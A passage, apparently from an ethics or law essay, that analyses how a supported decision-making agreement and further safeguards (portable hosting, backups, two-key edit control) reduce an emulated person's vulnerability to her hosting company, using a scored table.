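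This limits Edda's freedom of contract, and she might resent it. The Committee allows states to restrict legal capacity on grounds such as bankruptcy, if they do so on the same basis for everyone. A rule for everybody who runs on someone else's computer would in practice apply only to emulated persons, so it comes close to the kind of group rule that Article 12 was meant to end. The best defence is that the rule restricts Kessel much more than it restricts her. She can still accept or refuse an edit, change hosts or sack her supporter, but she cannot agree to let Kessel act in secret.

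### How vulnerable she remains

Edda needs several things from Kessel, and the agreement protects some better than others. The table below scores each of them on Chomanski's three measures: the number of independent providers, the importance of what they provide, and their discretion to withhold it. A score of 3 means Edda is about as vulnerable as she could be, and 0 means she is hardly vulnerable. The scores are judgements that show only whether things get better or worse, so they should not be added up.

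The last column assumes that five independent companies can run her files and that Birgit's office keeps a backup. It also assumes that the law treats her hardware as part of her body, and that changing her files requires one key from the operator and another from an outside office.

| What Edda needs | Measure | No agreement | Agreement alone | With portable hosting and hardware rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
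| Honest advice | Number of providers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | Importance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Operator's discretion | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| To keep running | Number of providers | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| | Importance | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | Operator's discretion | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| To be left unedited | Number of providers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | Importance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Operator's discretion | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On its own, the agreement most improves Edda's access to advice. Before, she had to take Kessel's word for what an edit would do, and now she can ask Paul, Birgit or the engineer. Kessel still carries her calls, so it could interfere with them, but that would be illegal and Birgit might find out.

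The agreement does much less to keep Edda running. Kessel now has to give notice and respect a standstill, which limits its discretion, but it is still the only company that can run her. If it goes bankrupt, Paul can explain the bankruptcy to her but can't keep her running. Portable hosting would reduce her dependence on Kessel. Chomanski adds in a footnote that some connections between providers can reduce vulnerability, as when one provider becomes more willing to help as another becomes less so. Five rival companies would protect Edda better than their number suggests if each would gladly take a customer Kessel had turned away, but hardly at all if they shared a list of troublesome customers.

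The backup makes her less dependent on any one company. If Kessel switched her off, she would lose some time and her most recent memories, but not her life, so long as she regards the restored version as herself. However, the backup also means that one more office holds a file that somebody could use to run her.

Unwanted edits are the hardest problem. Having five possible hosts helps less here, because only her current host can refrain from editing her, and a single edit could remove her wish to move. Nothing on the list makes staying the person she is matter less to her. The operator's discretion falls only to 1, because the two people who hold the keys could still agree to edit her.
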